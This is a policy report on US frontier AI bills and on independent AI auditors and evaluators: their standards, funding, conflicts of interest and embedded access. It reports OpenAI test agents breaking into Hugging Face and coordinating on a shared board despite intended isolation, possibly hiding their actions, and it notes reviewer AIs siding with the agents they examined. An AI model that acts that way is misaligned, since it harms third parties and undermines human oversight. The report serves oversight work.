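The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require model cards (published descriptions of a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would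 set uniform national standards for these to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

OpenAI backs the bill's requirement for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Most of the bill's duties are management-based, like those in Illinois, and would also leave auditors without criteria.

Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers its own draft. Under the draft, CNA reports, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them as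 long as the payment did not depend on the result. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

The draft differs greatly from the FAA model because the government would have to show a judge that the danger was imminent. Tests cannot reliably measure how dangerous a model is, so whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

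Congress had passed neither proposal by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so Obernolte or someone else would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They say it is still unclear what AI legislation is likely to look like.

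Those majorities are not enough to pass a law that Trump opposes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Even ending a filibuster, which takes 60 Senate votes, would require four Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills on frontier safety but calls their scope and timing uncertain. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire by December 31 will therefore start work before Congress can give them a national standard to apply.

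## Independent evaluators and audit standards

The six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. These auditors will need criteria for judging a company, access to its evidence, the competence to understand that evidence, and enough independence to report bad news. At the end of 2026, they have few agreed criteria, and developers largely decide how much access they get.

### What an auditor can certify

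Suppose a developer's policy requires it to test each new model for help with biological weapons, using at least 20 people in each group. It runs a small version of the biology trial imagined earlier. Six of the 20 graduates who use the new model write a workable plan for making a pathogen (30%), compared with five of the 20 who use last year's model (25%). The developer announces that the new model gives no significant extra help, and releases it. An auditor might then certify any of three things:

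- that the developer followed its own policy
- that its evidence supports its claim
- that the remaining risk is acceptable

The auditor can read the records to determine whether the developer followed its policy. The developer did follow it, because it ran the trial before release and with enough people.

Checking whether the evidence supports the claim takes some statistics. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

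1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

The new model might raise the success rate by as much as 33 points, so the developer has no basis for its announcement. To cut the margin of error to five points, the developer would need about 610 people in each group. An auditor can reach both conclusions without taking a view on how much danger society should accept.

Suppose the developer runs the larger trial and confirms a gain of five points. Nobody with public authority has set a limit for judging whether that gain is acceptable, so an auditor who approves the risk is deciding on the public's behalf while working under a private contract.

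### AVERI's four assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work on the most detailed plan for AI audits. It is a non-profit headed by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and it develops rules for audits but does not conduct them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Such an audit can establish whether a developer followed its policies and whether its evidence is sound. Brundage and colleagues do not propose an acceptable level of risk, and they say audits depend on someone supplying meaningful standards.

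They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
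| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and verifies more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the biology example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model and read the trial report that the developer supplied. An AAL-2 auditor might also question staff and find out whether the developer had left out trials with bad results. At AAL-3, the auditor might reconstruct the results from original records. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be confident that the developer had not forged those records or tested a weaker model than the one it released.

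The levels measure how much to trust an audit, not how safe the model is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model is dangerous. Customers may well miss this distinction, especially since Anthropic's numbered safety levels rise with the danger a model poses.

METR tried something like the company-wide approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. But each developer also approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

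An auditor who tests a model in March may know little about the version that the company runs in May. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals. The board inspects the work of accounting firms, and the SEC approves its rules. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. An AI equivalent could catch an auditor who had accepted the 20-person trial as proof, but it would need a defined limit on acceptable risk before it could catch one who had accepted too much.

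Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profits that evaluate models and could get work from such a system. This potential conflict of interest is hard to avoid in a small field, and some of the proposals, such as waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, would restrict evaluators too. The plan is mainly for developers that keep their models' weights private, and only part of it applies to open models.

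### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions". An evaluator that adopts it answers a list of questions about the conditions of its work and its conflicts of interest.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes one such disclosure. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but got only four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, the same period that the EU's code suggests. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. The disclosure is useful because readers can discount the result accordingly, but AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time, and an evaluator that insists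 on 20 days may lose its access to one that accepts fewer.

In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking developers to use several evaluation groups, give them the same access as in-house safety staff and leave them full editorial control, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also asked evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The same month, a new group focused on AI evaluation officially launched in New York before an audience of United Nations officials. McNerney, the sponsor of California's SB 813, gave the closing remarks and called on countries and developers to create standards committees.

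AEF-1 and the letter cover how evaluators should work, so neither helps them judge whether a risk is acceptable.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's members are themselves independent enough. He points to overlapping staff and boards, and to money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on existential risk. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others had made similar complaints by September.

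A charity that fears an AI catastrophe has no obvious reason to want a dangerous model approved, although some of the movement's large donors have also invested in Anthropic. A more practical worry is that a dozen groups with similar training and the same friends may overlook the same things. Requiring expertise also makes independence harder to achieve. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

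### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR carried out the best-documented outside inquiry so far, after agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them under contract from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

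OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on its premises at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data. The three visits totaled six days, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first the evaluators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. To estimate how much was missing, the evaluators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. They also found that about 1,200 agents had used this board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about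 700 of them joined the attack.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also did not look into how the behaviour arose in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The question of a wider pattern has looked more important since November, when California's Attorney General called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety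 agreement with four firms*.

The inquiry therefore produced good evidence about what the agents did. It could not establish that OpenAI had followed its own safety policy, because the safeguards and the response were out of scope. Its task also did not include judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The day before it reached the agreement, METR set out what a thorough inquiry would need. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues got interviews and transcripts, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves.

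The investigators also had more transcripts than they could read. If the average transcript contained 3 million tokens (short pieces of text), the whole set would hold nearly 3 billion words, and one person reading full-time would need almost a century to finish. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reviewing. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

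METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

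In a footnote, the evaluators admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it suggests that an evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access. METR needed OpenAI to let it in, and would need OpenAI to do so again. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

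### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, as NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants, and can notice problems that a week of testing before release would miss.

Anthropic announced its first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access and that Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. The companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, had warned about this kind of arrangement, citing Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In 2000,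 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It failed to stop the accounting fraud that brought Enron down in 2001.

A dispute over contact with evaluators began at OpenAI before the company had announced any embedded assessors. Around the start of October, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was being fired over his communication with METR, but gave no details. Balesni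 wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

OpenAI disputes their account. Its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the three were not dismissed for raising safety concerns and that OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

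OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if the company is right, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will share less. An embedding agreement should therefore state in writing what staff can discuss, and protect those who stay within those limits.

On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

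| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | It covers less than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
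| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest announced stay, with six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's team, can refuse its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. In return, Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

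Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the outside teams and choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, added that none of the teams can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to employees it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

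The larger gap, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The pilots mostly assess evidence. Apollo, for example, will examine OpenAI's claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. This work is valuable and difficult, but checking whether a company kept its promises requires much less new science, and OpenAI has left it out. The pilots also will not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

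### Who pays the evaluators

Most evaluators are small non-profits funded by donations. METR's largest grant, announced in 2024, was about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic collaboration. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. By contrast, the British government started what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023.

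METR does not accept payment from developers, but it has disclosed that its free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute $9.5 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company would hire its own assessor. A $50 million contribution would buy 125 times the computing that METR used in its six days at OpenAI.

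The money would be adequate, but participation would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded, and having an independent non-profit run the fund. A company that disliked an assessor's findings could stop contributing or refuse to let the assessor in. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment, but the fund would need nearly all the leading developers to join.

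**Assignment by a third party.** The best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from companies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired and paid its own pollution auditor. From 2009 to 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements.

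Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

This strongly supports assigning auditors, paying them centrally and rechecking their work, though the experiment mostly tested the three together. It also depended on a numerical limit and on measurements that a second engineer could repeat at the same chimney. An assigned AI auditor should be more honest about whether a developer followed its policy and whether its evidence supports its claims. Assignment alone would not help the auditor judge how much risk is acceptable, because AI has no equivalent of the particulate limit.

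A government can pay outside evaluators or employ its own. Brundage and colleagues note that the British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Public employees do not depend on developers for contracts, but their budget depends on politicians, who may lose interest or want a favorable result. Both institutes, like METR, also need a developer's permission to test its models.

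Germany's technical inspection associations (TÜVs) began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and its successors now certify products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie cite this history as a reason to create trusted AI inspectors before the first AI disaster, although the boiler association was founded after an explosion.

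Manufacturers commonly choose and pay the TÜVs, so the TÜVs do not solve the payment problem. They rely on official accreditation, detailed standards and a reputation worth protecting. This works well for something like car brakes, where a second inspector can repeat the test.

TÜV Rheinland audited and approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, for years. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company was filling implants with industrial silicone, which it had hidden from the auditors. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's procedures, but patients assumed that someone had checked what was inside the implants. A certificate that an AI developer had followed its own policy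 could mislead the public in the same way.

Whoever pays them, evaluators also need a legal right of access to developers' models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal mandate would change that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations often do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Even so, a developer that must admit an auditor chosen by somebody else cannot punish a critical report by withholding its next model. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but will still let developers choose the auditor.
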